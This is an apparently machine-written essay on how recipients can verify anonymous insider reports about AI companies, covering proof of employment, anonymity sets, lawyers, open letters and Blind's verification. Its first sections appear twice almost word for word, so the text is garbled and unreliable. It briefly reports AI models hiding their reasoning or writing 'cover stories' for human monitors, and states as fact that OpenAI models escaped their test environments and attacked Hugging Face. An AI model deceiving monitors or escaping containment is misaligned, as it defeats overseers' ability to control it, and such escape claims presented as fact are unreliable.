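# Verifying anonymous insider reports about AI developers without exposing the source

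## What a recipient has to establish, and what the source risks

People who work at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes anonymously report danger or wrongdoing there to journalists, regulators, legislators or nonprofit organisations, or post about it on a public forum. The recipient is whoever receives such a report and must judge it. People usually judge a stranger's claim by finding out who the stranger is, but an anonymous source wants to prevent that. One old solution is for a trusted person to meet the source, check who they are and vouch for them. Recent cryptographic methods let a source show that they work at a company without revealing which employee they are.

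Most published cases from this industry are anonymous. *New AIWI Resource*, a collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from leading AI developers and big technology firms. It leaves out reports that recipients threw away, which nobody can count. Insiders still speak anonymously to journalists. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

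### Four questions

Suppose a nonprofit receives an unsigned message from someone who says she works at an AI company. She writes that its newest model failed a safety test in the spring and that managers left the failure out of the report they published with the model. She attaches a screenshot and a four-page internal memo. The nonprofit needs to find out four things.

1. Does the sender work there, or did she once? Evidence on this point, whether or not it reveals her name, is a proof of employment.
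2. Was she placed to know? Her basis of knowledge is how she came by the claim: she ran the test, or sat in the meeting, or heard about it over lunch.
3. Are the documents genuine, and has anyone altered them?
4. Is the claim true? Evidence for it that does not depend on her word is corroboration.

A yes to one of these questions usually makes a yes to the others somewhat more likely, which is why people treat them as one. But a salesperson at the company can have a real work email address and no access to the safety team's results. An engineer who ran the test may attach a genuine memo and still be wrong about the concealment, because the team may have found a fault in the test, repeated it and published the new result. An outsider who got the memo from a friend could be lying about her job but right about everything else.

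A post about Meta's Llama 4 models shows how complicated this can be in practice. In April 2025, just after the models' release, someone who claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI group wrote on a Chinese-language forum that company leadership had "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process". Benchmarks are standard tests, and training on their questions inflates a model's scores. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster had submitted a resignation in protest and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. They had "also heard" that Meta's vice-president of AI resigned for the same reason.

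Nobody outside Meta established that the poster worked there; VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* described the post as unverified and its readers as sceptical. The remark about leadership reads as first-hand, but the one about the vice-president is hearsay by the poster's own account. An outsider could also have supplied it, because VentureBeat noted that Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of research and presumably the person meant, had announced her departure on LinkedIn the week before. She expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers, though people often write such things when they leave. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that the claim of training on test sets was "simply not true". The poster had described a suggestion to do this, however, and Al-Dahle denied that it was done, so both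 could be accurate.

Months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Nobody could doubt that he worked at Meta, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also records his statement that he had had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so it is unclear what he based the remark on. He was also describing a different practice from the one in the anonymous claim, which was that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Outsiders had spotted this within days, and Meta had itself labelled the version on one popular ranking site an "experimental chat version". His remark therefore supports a related claim but adds little support to the anonymous one about test sets.

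A claim can also be corroborated without anyone knowing who made it. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The two models' parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, had a correlation of 0.927, while similar models are usually below 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI 16*. A self-described Huawei employee published an account on the code-sharing site GitHub that alleged deliberate appropriation. Huawei's lab answered that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Anyone with the two sets of parameters can repeat the comparison without knowing who HonestAGI are. The meaning of the correlation is open to argument, and comparing parameters cannot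 show what Huawei's engineers intended. The allegation that they acted deliberately depends on whether the GitHub author was there.

Documents also need someone to explain them. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) quoted a journalist, Rigaud, who said fact-checking is much easier with a source like Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the company's files and was ready to help reporters understand them. She called this the exception. If the memo in the invented case contained the line "eval 7: fail (see note)" and the sender had stopped answering, the nonprofit would have no way to see the note.

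### Two errors, and who pays for them

The recipient can believe a fake or dismiss a true report.

A forged report first harms the people it accuses. In November 2023, on the day Sam Altman got his job back as OpenAI's chief executive, Elon Musk posted a link to an unsigned letter that accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of "deceit and manipulation". Gizmodo, which reprinted the letter, described it as "supposedly written by former OpenAI employees". Whether or not the letter was genuine, the accusation reached a very large audience before anyone had shown that its authors had ever worked at OpenAI. A recipient who vouches for a forgery also loses credibility and makes the next genuine insider less likely to be believed.

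Dismissing a true report harms the public and means the source took a risk for nothing. The recipient usually faces no consequences, because readers don't find out about a story that a newspaper decided not to run. I expect this to push cautious institutions towards dismissing reports.

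## What a recipient has to establish, and what the source risks

People who work at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes anonymously report danger or wrongdoing there to journalists, regulators, legislators or nonprofit organisations, or post about it on a public forum. The recipient is whoever receives such a report and must judge it. Most people judge a stranger's word by finding out who the stranger is, which an anonymous source wants to prevent. In one long-established method, a trusted person meets the source, checks who they are and vouches for them. Newer cryptographic methods let a source show that they work at a company without revealing which employee they are.

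The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, covers 16 anonymous reports and six named whistleblowers in its *New AIWI Resource*, all from leading AI developers and big technology firms. The collection is incomplete, because nobody can count the reports that recipients discarded. Journalists also rely on unnamed insiders. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

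### Four questions

Suppose a nonprofit receives an unsigned message. The sender writes that she works at an AI company, that its newest model failed a safety test in the spring, and that managers left the failure out of the report they published with the model. She attaches a screenshot and a four-page internal memo. The nonprofit needs to find out four things.

1. Does the sender work there, or did she once? Evidence on this point, whether or not it reveals her name, is a proof of employment.
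2. Was she placed to know? Her basis of knowledge is how she came by the claim: she ran the test, or sat in the meeting, or heard about it over lunch.
3. Are the documents genuine, and has anyone altered them?
4. Is the claim true? Evidence for it that does not depend on her word is corroboration.

A yes to one of these questions usually makes a yes to the others somewhat more likely, which is why people treat them as one question. But a salesperson at the company has a real work email address and can't see the safety team's results. An engineer who ran the test may attach a genuine memo and still be wrong about the concealment, because the team may have found a fault in the test, repeated it and published the new results. Conversely, an outsider who got the memo from a friend could be lying about her job and right about everything else.

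A post about Meta's Llama 4 models shows how complicated this gets in practice. In April 2025, just after the models' release, someone who claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI group wrote on a Chinese-language forum that company leadership had "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process". Benchmarks are standard tests, and a model trained on the test questions gets scores that overstate its ability. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster had submitted a resignation in protest and had asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. They had "also heard" that Meta's vice-president of AI resigned for the same reason.

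The post was published without proof of employment, and VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* noted that forum users doubted it. The poster's basis of knowledge varies between claims. The remark about leadership reads as first-hand, while the one about the vice-president is hearsay on the poster's own account. An outsider could also have supplied the latter, because Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of research and presumably the person the poster had in mind, had announced her departure on LinkedIn the week before. She expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers, though departing employees often write such things. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, disputed the post's truth, saying that the claim of training on test sets was "simply not true". However, the poster had said that this was suggested, and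 Al-Dahle denied that it was done, so both could be accurate.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, whose employment there nobody could doubt, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reported that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so it is unclear how he knew. He was also describing the team's use of different models for different benchmarks, which is not what the anonymous source alleged. Outsiders had spotted this within days, and Meta had itself labelled the version on one popular ranking site an "experimental chat version". His remark therefore supports a related claim but does little to confirm or refute the anonymous claim about test sets.

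Outsiders can also corroborate a claim without knowing who made it. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The two models' parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, had a correlation of 0.927, while similar models usually have correlations below 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI 16*. A self-described Huawei employee published an account on the code-sharing site GitHub that alleged deliberate appropriation. Huawei's lab answered that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Anyone with the two sets of parameters can repeat the comparison, even if they don't know who HonestAGI are. The meaning of the correlation is open to argument, and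 no calculation on the parameters can show what Huawei's engineers intended. The allegation about intent depends heavily on whether the GitHub author was there.

Documents also need someone to explain them. GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, quoted a journalist, Rigaud, who said fact-checking is much easier with a source like Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the company's files and was ready to help reporters understand them. She called such sources the exception. In the invented case, the memo might contain the line "eval 7: fail (see note)", and if the sender has stopped answering, nobody at the nonprofit will see the note.

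### Two errors, and who pays for them

The recipient can believe a fake or dismiss a true report.

A fake report first harms the people it accuses. In November 2023, on the day Sam Altman got his job back as OpenAI's chief executive, Elon Musk posted a link to a letter "supposedly written by former OpenAI employees", as Gizmodo put it, which accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of "deceit and manipulation". Gizmodo reprinted the letter. Whoever wrote it, the accusation reached a very large audience while its authorship was still unconfirmed. A recipient who vouches for a forgery also loses credibility, and the next genuine insider will find it harder to be heard.

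Dismissing a true report harms the public, and the source has run the risk for nothing. The recipient usually loses nothing, because readers do not find out about a story that a newspaper decided against. This gives a cautious institution a reason to lean towards dismissal, though the harm can be serious. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes two employees who emailed executives to say that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations. Nobody can know whether closer monitoring would have prevented this. The executives knew who had written to them, so a recipient can be sure of the source's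 identity and basis of knowledge and still make the wrong decision.

With the evidence fixed, a recipient can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Better evidence reduces both, but much of it has to come from the source, and each piece narrows down who she could be. Nora Trapp, who described a project by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab and the whistleblowing nonprofit Psst, said the aim was to verify "just enough" of a person's identity to give confidence in the complaint. How much is enough depends partly on how many impostors there are. Psst's fieldwork suggested relatively few at government agencies, big technology companies and universities, and Trapp expected lawyers and journalists to filter out the rest. This is practitioners' impression rather than a count, and it holds best where a human reads the report before it is published, which doesn't happen on a public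 forum.

### Who might identify the source

The anonymity set is all the people who, on the available information, could be the source. Every added detail can shrink it, and how much protection a set of a given size offers is a question of probability. For example, if the person who wrote the Llama 4 post told the truth, Meta's managers needed only to look for a researcher who had just resigned and had asked to come off the author list, and there cannot have been many. The details most useful to Meta in identifying the poster were also the ones that made the story convincing to strangers.

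The **employer** is usually the most dangerous observer because it starts with the most information. It can read work email, and it can generally see which websites staff visit from its network, as Trapp pointed out. Sending a confirmation link to a work address to verify employment may therefore alert the employer. The employer also has records of who opened a file and who attended a meeting. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) treats the organisation under investigation as the adversary and assumes it has near-complete knowledge of its own affairs. In the paper's example, an employee reports to an auditor in confidence and the auditor soon opens an investigation. If only a few people had access to the information, the company can roughly infer who spoke from the investigation alone, even though nobody leaked the report. Whistleblowers frequently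 face retaliation, so the company's guess matters even without proof.

A **platform or intermediary** may hold the source's name. An intermediary is a person or organisation that learns the source's identity, checks it and vouches for the source to others. A website that verifies work addresses can end up with a similar record. Thieves can steal such records and staff can misuse them. Because of this risk, Psst and the Harvard lab designed a store that splits each encrypted disclosure between independent servers, so that no single operator, including Psst, can read it.

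A court order can force a journalist or a platform to hand over only the information they have, which accounts for much of the interest in proving a source's employment without revealing their name.

A careless recipient can expose a source without meaning to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which discusses how inspectors might check that AI developers comply with a treaty, recommends that every employee's visit to the inspectors last the same length of time, because a longer interview would reveal who had something to tell. It acknowledges that sending everyone may be impractical at very large suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each. A journalist can similarly expose a source by reading a memo's exact wording to the company's press office.

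### Why AI developers are a hard case

Outsiders can check some claims about a model once the company has released it. Within days of the Llama 4 release, a user had run one version through 225 coding tasks and got a score of 16%, well below comparable older models. This showed a discrepancy between the published scores and the product, but not that Meta had trained on test questions. Outsiders cannot run unreleased models, so Mills's readers cannot test her sources' claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", which is compatible with almost anything the sources may have seen. More than two dozen sources is a lot, but colleagues repeat each other, and readers cannot tell from the number how many of them saw a test result themselves.

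*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies trade secrecy, copyright and the opacity of AI systems as barriers to disclosure, and presents whistleblowing as one way past them. But a recipient who has the evidence may still be unable to interpret it. Whether a model "failed" a safety test can depend on the instructions it received, the number of attempts, the pass mark and whether the test worked at all. A regulator without specialists would need outside help, and the people best able to provide it often work for the developer or its competitors.

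A source is also easier to identify when few people know what she reports. A company may have thousands of employees, but only five may have worked on a particular test. The better placed the source was to know, the smaller her anonymity set, and the very specialised work and secrecy at AI developers make it smaller still. *Call on AI companies*, which argues for publishing whistleblowing policies, quotes a demand by current and former AI employees for "a verifiably anonymous process" to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent organisations. Verifiability and anonymity are hard to combine, and most of the technical work is aimed at providing both.

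### Hashes, public keys and digital signatures

Much of that work uses two tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a message that changes if the message changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint alone, but anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by hashing it. A source could publish the hash of a memo today and the memo next year, and anyone could then check that she had not altered it in between.

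A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a toy version, the fingerprint of a memo is 5, the company's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the memo, the company multiplies seven 5s together, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check it, anyone can multiply three 14s together, which gives 2,744, divide by 33 and get the remainder 5, which matches the memo. If a forger changes the memo so that its fingerprint is 6, the check still gives 5, so the two no longer match. Anyone could find a secret key as small as 7 by trial, but real keys of this type have hundreds of digits, and nobody has a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key.

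A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact text. It does not show that the text is true or identify the person who hands it over, and the recipient still needs good grounds for thinking that the public key belongs to the company. Company mail servers commonly sign outgoing email under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), but as Trapp warned, anyone who has received such an email could pass it off as their own. The signature covers the sender's address along with the text, so the check fails if the source blacks out the name. She can show the whole email and expose someone, possibly herself, or show a redacted one that nobody can verify. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, are an attempt to avoid that choice.

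## A trusted person checks the identity and vouches for it

The oldest way to verify an anonymous source is through an intermediary. The source shows the intermediary something that ties her to the company. The intermediary checks it, destroys the record or keeps it somewhere safe, and tells everyone else only that she is a "verified employee". Newspaper readers are used to this. When Mills reported what unnamed staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had told her, readers had to trust that she and her editors knew who those people were.

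The intermediary needs something to check the source against. For ordinary petitions, this is usually a register. In the standard arrangement, according to IPTF's *resilient civic participation*, published by a body linked to the Ethereum blockchain, an organiser collects the signatures and a separate authority compares each one with a population register or a digital ID. People who sign a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's formal petition, must give a national identity or passport number in 18 of the 27 member states. But an AI company holds its own staff register, and the organisers of a protest letter can hardly ask the company whether a signatory works there. They have to use things the company has already issued, such as a work email account, a badge or a job offer.

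### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on the military use of its models. Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same demands. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and roughly half the signers had withheld their names. The organisers said they had no affiliation with any AI company, political party or advocacy group. This made them more neutral, but it also meant they could not simply recognise signers as colleagues.

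The organisers themselves described their checks and their mistakes. A signer could fill in a Google Form while logged in to a work account. Such a form can record the account's address, and only the company can issue accounts on its domain, so the organisers did not have to rely on a typed address. A signer could also give a work address and respond to a confirmation email, which shows that they can open that mailbox. Anyone who preferred to avoid company systems could send a badge or an offer letter for manual review.

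These routes prove slightly different things. Companies normally close people's accounts when they leave, so the form and the email are good evidence that the signer works there now. A former employee may still have an offer letter or a photograph of a badge. Engadget reported that all the signers were verified as current employees, but former staff could also sign the letter, and an offer letter can't distinguish the two groups. Companies also give accounts and badges to contractors, so a signer verified by either may be a contractor rather than an employee.

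The routes also leave different traces. The confirmation email passes through the employer's mail server. A Google employee who uses a Google Form puts her signature on her employer's computers and has to trust that nobody there looks for it. If she photographs her badge with her own phone, her employer need never see the picture, but the organisers then have her name and probably her face. A single person reviewed these documents, which limits how many people could leak them but leaves nobody to catch the reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer from outside the company may also never have seen a genuine badge, which makes a forgery harder to spot.

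The organisers deleted anonymous signers' details within 24 hours, after which a thief or a court could not obtain them from the organisers. The deletion also left them unable to recognise repeat signatures. If an engineer signed anonymously through the form on Monday and signed again on Thursday by sending a photograph of her badge, the organisers would have her name but could not tell whether one of the earlier "Anonymous, Google" entries was hers.

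Storing a hash of each address instead of the address itself would not hide employees' identities from their employer. The organisers could still hash Thursday's address and check whether the result was already on file. But if Google obtained the stored hashes, it could hash every address in its staff directory and look for matches. A laptop can compute a few hundred thousand hashes in about a second. Mixing a secret number into each hash would stop outsiders from testing addresses this way, but only while the number stayed secret, so the organisers would again have a record to guard.

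The organisers admitted to one false signature, which somebody had made through a bug, and two duplicates. These three errors are less than one per cent of the 450 signatures that Engadget counted. The true number could be higher, because the organisers could only report errors they found, and a duplicate among the anonymous signers would be very hard to find after the deletion.

False signatures are also more likely to survive among anonymous signers, because nobody can disown an entry that reads "Anonymous, Google". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes open letters about AI, puts every published signature through email verification, spam and duplicate filters and a human review, and confirms some by contacting the person directly. Because the names are public, people can also disown signatures they didn't make. When Yann LeCun's name appeared on the institute's 2023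 letter calling for a pause in AI development, he announced that he had not signed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Of the 1,134 signers in a copy of the first day's list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 gave a name and 267 appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer.

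It is unclear how the organisers checked those 267 people. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) calls the signers identity-verified but gives no method. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) give the total without mentioning a check. Readers cannot tell whether an anonymous signer clicked a link in a work mailbox, sent a badge or was vouched for by a colleague, and these methods deserve different amounts of trust. The February letter had fewer signers and more known errors, but a sceptic could examine its procedure and find the weak points.

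An OpenAI employee widely known online as "roon" appears on the list under that pen name. According to an exchange reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he had signed with his real name and the organisers decided that the pen name was "cooler". Nobody was hurt, and the pen name was already famous. But the organisers chose which name the public saw, so a signer who asks for anonymity is relying on them not to publish the real name by accident.

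Anonymous signers from the larger companies were hard to identify from the public list. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi also reproduced, counted 546 Anthropic signatures and found 5,567 employees on LinkedIn, so someone listed as "Anonymous, Anthropic" could be any of roughly 5,000 people who had not signed by name. The same label would offer far less protection to staff of the much smaller companies on the list, and the pool of possible signers shrinks every time a colleague signs openly. An employer that kept a copy of a confirmation email could identify the signer from it, whatever the size of the company.

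Fewer than a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous, compared with about half in February. This was probably in large part because most signers were agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Meta employees had more reason to hesitate because, although the company's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

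In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which called for a "verifiably anonymous process" and asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* counted more than a dozen signers, about half of them anonymous. Every signer who still worked at OpenAI withheld their name. The group was small and included many former colleagues, so an organiser could have known each signer personally, which is probably better evidence than a badge. Relying on personal knowledge doesn't scale to a thousand strangers. "Pacing the Frontier" had grown to 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, so its organisers were still accepting people days after the launch and had to recognise any who came back.

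### A lawyer who knows the client's name

Lawyers offer a version of this service with legal penalties behind it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, accepts anonymous tips from anyone, but a tipster who wants to stay anonymous and remain eligible for a reward must go through a lawyer. Suppose the woman who wrote to the nonprofit about the failed safety test believes that her company also misled its investors about it. She would go through these steps:

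1. She fills in the SEC's form for tips, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks her identity and reviews the form.
3. The lawyer submits the information without her name. They certify that they have verified who she is, and that the information is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge.
4. The lawyer keeps the signed original. She must consent in advance, with no right to withdraw, to the SEC seeing it if the agency suspects that she knowingly lied. The lawyer must then hand it over within seven days.
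5. Before the SEC pays her a reward, she must tell the agency who she is.

This works because the lawyer keeps a record of the client's identity. Once the organisers of the February letter had deleted their files, an impostor who had signed it could no longer be identified from them, but an impostor who lies to the SEC leaves a signed record of their identity in the lawyer's files. The lawyer's licence is also at stake. The SEC can send questions through the lawyer for months without learning the client's name, and a lawyer who files two tips from the same client would know that they came from one person.

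The drawback is that a record exists, and attorney-client privilege protects less of it than people often assume. Privilege lets a client stop her lawyer from revealing what they said to each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. It covers what she told the lawyer about the concealment, but not the underlying facts, so if investigators question her directly, she cannot refuse to describe a meeting just because she also described it to her lawyer. Giving the lawyer the four-page memo does not make it privileged, because it existed before she asked for advice.

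US courts do not generally treat a client's name as privileged, except where the name would give away the confidential advice itself. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a lawyer had sent the tax authorities a cheque on behalf of clients he did not name, and a federal appeals court ruled that he could withhold their names. Later courts have read the exception narrowly. Lawyers also have a broader professional duty of confidentiality, which forbids them from volunteering a client's name but which a court order can normally override. A petition organiser or a sympathetic friend has neither protection, so a source who can choose is usually safer with a lawyer, at least if the intermediary has to keep any records.

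A lawyer can also vouch for a client to a newspaper or nonprofit without the SEC's forms, but the recipient then has only the lawyer's reputation to go on. The lawyer is an advocate and wants people to believe the client. Many whistleblower lawyers work for a share of the reward, which gives them good reason both to turn away weak cases and to present the rest as favorably as possible.

### What the vouching proves

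A recipient cannot be more confident that the source works at the company than they are in the intermediary. The recipient has to ask whether the intermediary is honest, whether the intermediary checked competently, and whether the intermediary has an interest in the answer. If the intermediary passes, the recipient has proof of employment.

A petition needs little more than confirmation that its signers are real employees and that each signed once. Several signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to show people at rival companies how many of their peers shared their concern, and a few errors do no harm to that purpose. If 447 of the 450 signatures on the February letter were genuine, its message to the management of Google and OpenAI was the same.

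Even then, a signature reveals less about the signer's views than it seems to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers' comments often disagree with each other. One OpenAI employee called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one. An Anthropic employee wrote that he did not believe the current pace of development was yet dangerous, and a researcher at Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly. The signers had agreed to one request to the US government, and the statement's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that all comments are personal.

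A factual report is a harder case because there is often only one source, so other sources can't offset an error about her. How she knows what she reports also matters. Nicholas Joseph, who signed by name, wrote that he leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude, and that every month the models do more of the work themselves. Readers can see how he knows this and give the claim a lot of weight. If the same words came from "Anonymous, Anthropic", they could have come from a recruiter or a salesperson, since the list includes both. An intermediary could restore most of the weight by adding "who leads pretraining", but that would reduce the anonymity set from about 5,000 people to one.

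An intermediary who has spent hours with the source can verify more than a petition organiser who glanced at her badge. They can ask how she knows, notice when her story changes, and tell the recipient that she was at a relevant meeting without saying which one. They can also pass on later questions. If the nonprofit wants to know what the note beside "eval 7: fail" contained, her lawyer can ask her, but an organiser who has deleted her details cannot.

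## Verified-employee platforms: Blind and Fishbowl

Blind is an app where people discuss work anonymously, with their employer's name shown beside their posts. A Korean start-up built it and opened it to US users in 2015, according to The Outline, and it now claims more than 12 million verified members. Blind does roughly what the organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" did, but for thousands of companies and without an end date. It checks that a person works for a company, claims to cut the link between the person and the check, and then vouches for her employment to readers. An employee of an AI company can publish a report there within minutes, with some proof of employment, and doesn't have to give her name to a lawyer or journalist.

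### How Blind admits a user

Suppose the woman with the safety-test memo decides to post on Blind. WorkLife (2022) described the usual route:

1. She enters her work email address in the app.
2. Blind sends a verification code to that address.
3. She types the code into the app.
4. Blind disconnects the address from her account and gives her a unique username.

Kim, one of Blind's founders, claimed in HCAMag's *How firm offers employee insights that won't come up* that the system deletes each user's email address after sign-up and that neither he nor his co-founder has access to users' information. Blind also says it cannot recover a forgotten password, which fits the claim because websites normally reset a password by emailing the address on file. But a company could keep the addresses and still refuse to reset passwords, so this is only weak evidence that Blind deletes them.

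According to Blind's App Store description of October 2024, a user who forgets her password has to open a new account with her work email. If Blind cannot connect her address to the old account, it presumably cannot close that account when she opens the new one. She could later find the old password and appear in a discussion as two people from the same company. Blind could prevent this only by keeping some record of the addresses, even if just as hashes.

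Blind has also changed its verification requirements and its privacy claims. In October 2024 it required a work email for full participation and said it verified people without "storing emails". Blind still says it separates verification from activity, but its current description omits the statement about emails, which may be only a wording change. The new requirements matter more, because people can now verify with "work email, Linkedin or your work history". Anyone can list any employer on a LinkedIn profile, so the value of that route depends on what Blind checks there, which the description doesn't explain. If posts carry the same label for all three routes, a careful reader has to assume the poster used the weakest one.

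### The 2018 exposure

In December 2018, a security researcher who goes by Mossab H found that Blind had left a server open, and he shared the data with TechCrunch reporter Zack Whittaker. Gizmodo's *Blind Says Security Lapse That Exposed User Data Was ‘Our Mistake’* reported that the server held users' work email addresses in plain text. It also held passwords scrambled with MD5, a method experts had considered insecure for decades, and Whittaker unscrambled several with a tool on a public website. Blind estimated that the lapse affected about 10% of its users, those who had signed up or logged in between 1 November and 19 December.

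Kyum Kim, then head of Blind's US operations, said the company had copied the data to a test environment while improving a troubleshooting program. He said that Blind's main database held no plain-text emails, and that for more than 90% of users it was still true that "we cannot identify anyone even with full access to our servers".

Kim may have been right about the main database. But people who had only logged in were also affected, so the addresses evidently still passed through Blind's systems long after sign-up. The separation therefore depended on every engineer who turned on a log or copied data remembering not to keep the addresses, and for about seven weeks someone kept them.

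The server also contained posts and private comments, according to LinuxSecurity. TechCrunch did not find any comments linked to email addresses, but a thief with a user's address and unscrambled password could presumably have logged in as her and read what she had written. The address alone would have revealed to an employer that she used Blind.

There is a little evidence from an employer. When a Facebook employee complained about transphobic messages from colleagues on Blind, the company told Gizmodo that they "weren't able to find out who posted them" because the posters had used an anonymous third-party service. Either a very large employer with a reason to look could not identify the posters, or it preferred to say that it couldn't. Harvard's *Blind*, a short case study of the company, called it uncertain how well the app lives up to its claim of anonymity and observed that users seemed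 to trust it anyway. Users have to take that claim on trust because they cannot inspect Blind's servers.

### What the employer can see

Like the February letter's confirmation emails, Blind's code passes through the employer's mail server, where the employer can also block it. ETHGlobal's *zkblind*, a project from a programming competition, started from the problem that a company can keep its staff from joining Blind by blocking the app's emails. The Outline reported that Uber once blocked the app on its company Wi-Fi. An employee can get round a Wi-Fi block by using mobile data, but she can't get round a mail filter if she needs the code.

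An employer that quietly records who receives verification codes is more dangerous to a source than one that blocks the codes. But in 2017 Blind claimed 6,200 verified users at Google, so even if Google had logged every code, it could only have narrowed the author of an anonymous "Google" post to those 6,200 people, which would not have helped it much.

A source is easier to identify at an AI developer with 1,000 staff. Suppose 150 of them have received a Blind verification code over the years, two of them in the week before a post about a failed safety test. Managers know that five people worked on the test. If one of those five also received a code that week, managers have a suspect, even though Blind has disclosed nothing. The source would have been safer if she had joined a year earlier, before she had anything to report, but few people plan that far ahead.

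Verifying through LinkedIn does not involve the employer's mail server, but Blind sees, at least briefly, a profile that normally shows the employee's name and photograph. Some newer tools try to avoid both problems with zero-knowledge proofs. One, zkblind, relies on a welcome email the employee already has, and another, StealthNote, uses a Google login (Lisa A., *StealthNote*, 2025).

### Old, borrowed and sold accounts

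A mailbox check shows only that a user had access to a company mailbox on the day of the check. If an engineer joins Blind in January and her employer closes her mailbox in March, Blind isn't notified. If Blind has truly disconnected her address from her account, it also can't tell which account's company label to remove. Her posts in June could still appear under the company's name unless Blind asks her to verify again. Repeating the check would fix this, but each repeat sends another email through the employer's server.

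Former employees are often good sources, and some can speak more freely. But readers take the label to mean that the poster still works at the company, which may no longer be true. If the poster left months ago, their claim about a test run last week is hearsay at best.

Nothing in the sign-up procedure prevents an employee from lending or selling her login. A buyer needs only the address and password, or a phone that is already logged in. Public evidence of a trade in Blind accounts is lacking, so this is a possibility rather than a known problem. A short seller or a rival might pay for a label that makes a rumour about an AI company look like an inside report, and Blind would have trouble noticing because it claims not to know who opened the account.

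### Fishbowl and Glassdoor

Fishbowl offers similar conversations, organised by profession as well as by company. Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, bought it in 2021. The employer guide *Fishbowl* reported that users registered with a work or student email address and that, in its test, the app checked the user's profession through LinkedIn. Users can appear anonymously as an employee of a named company.

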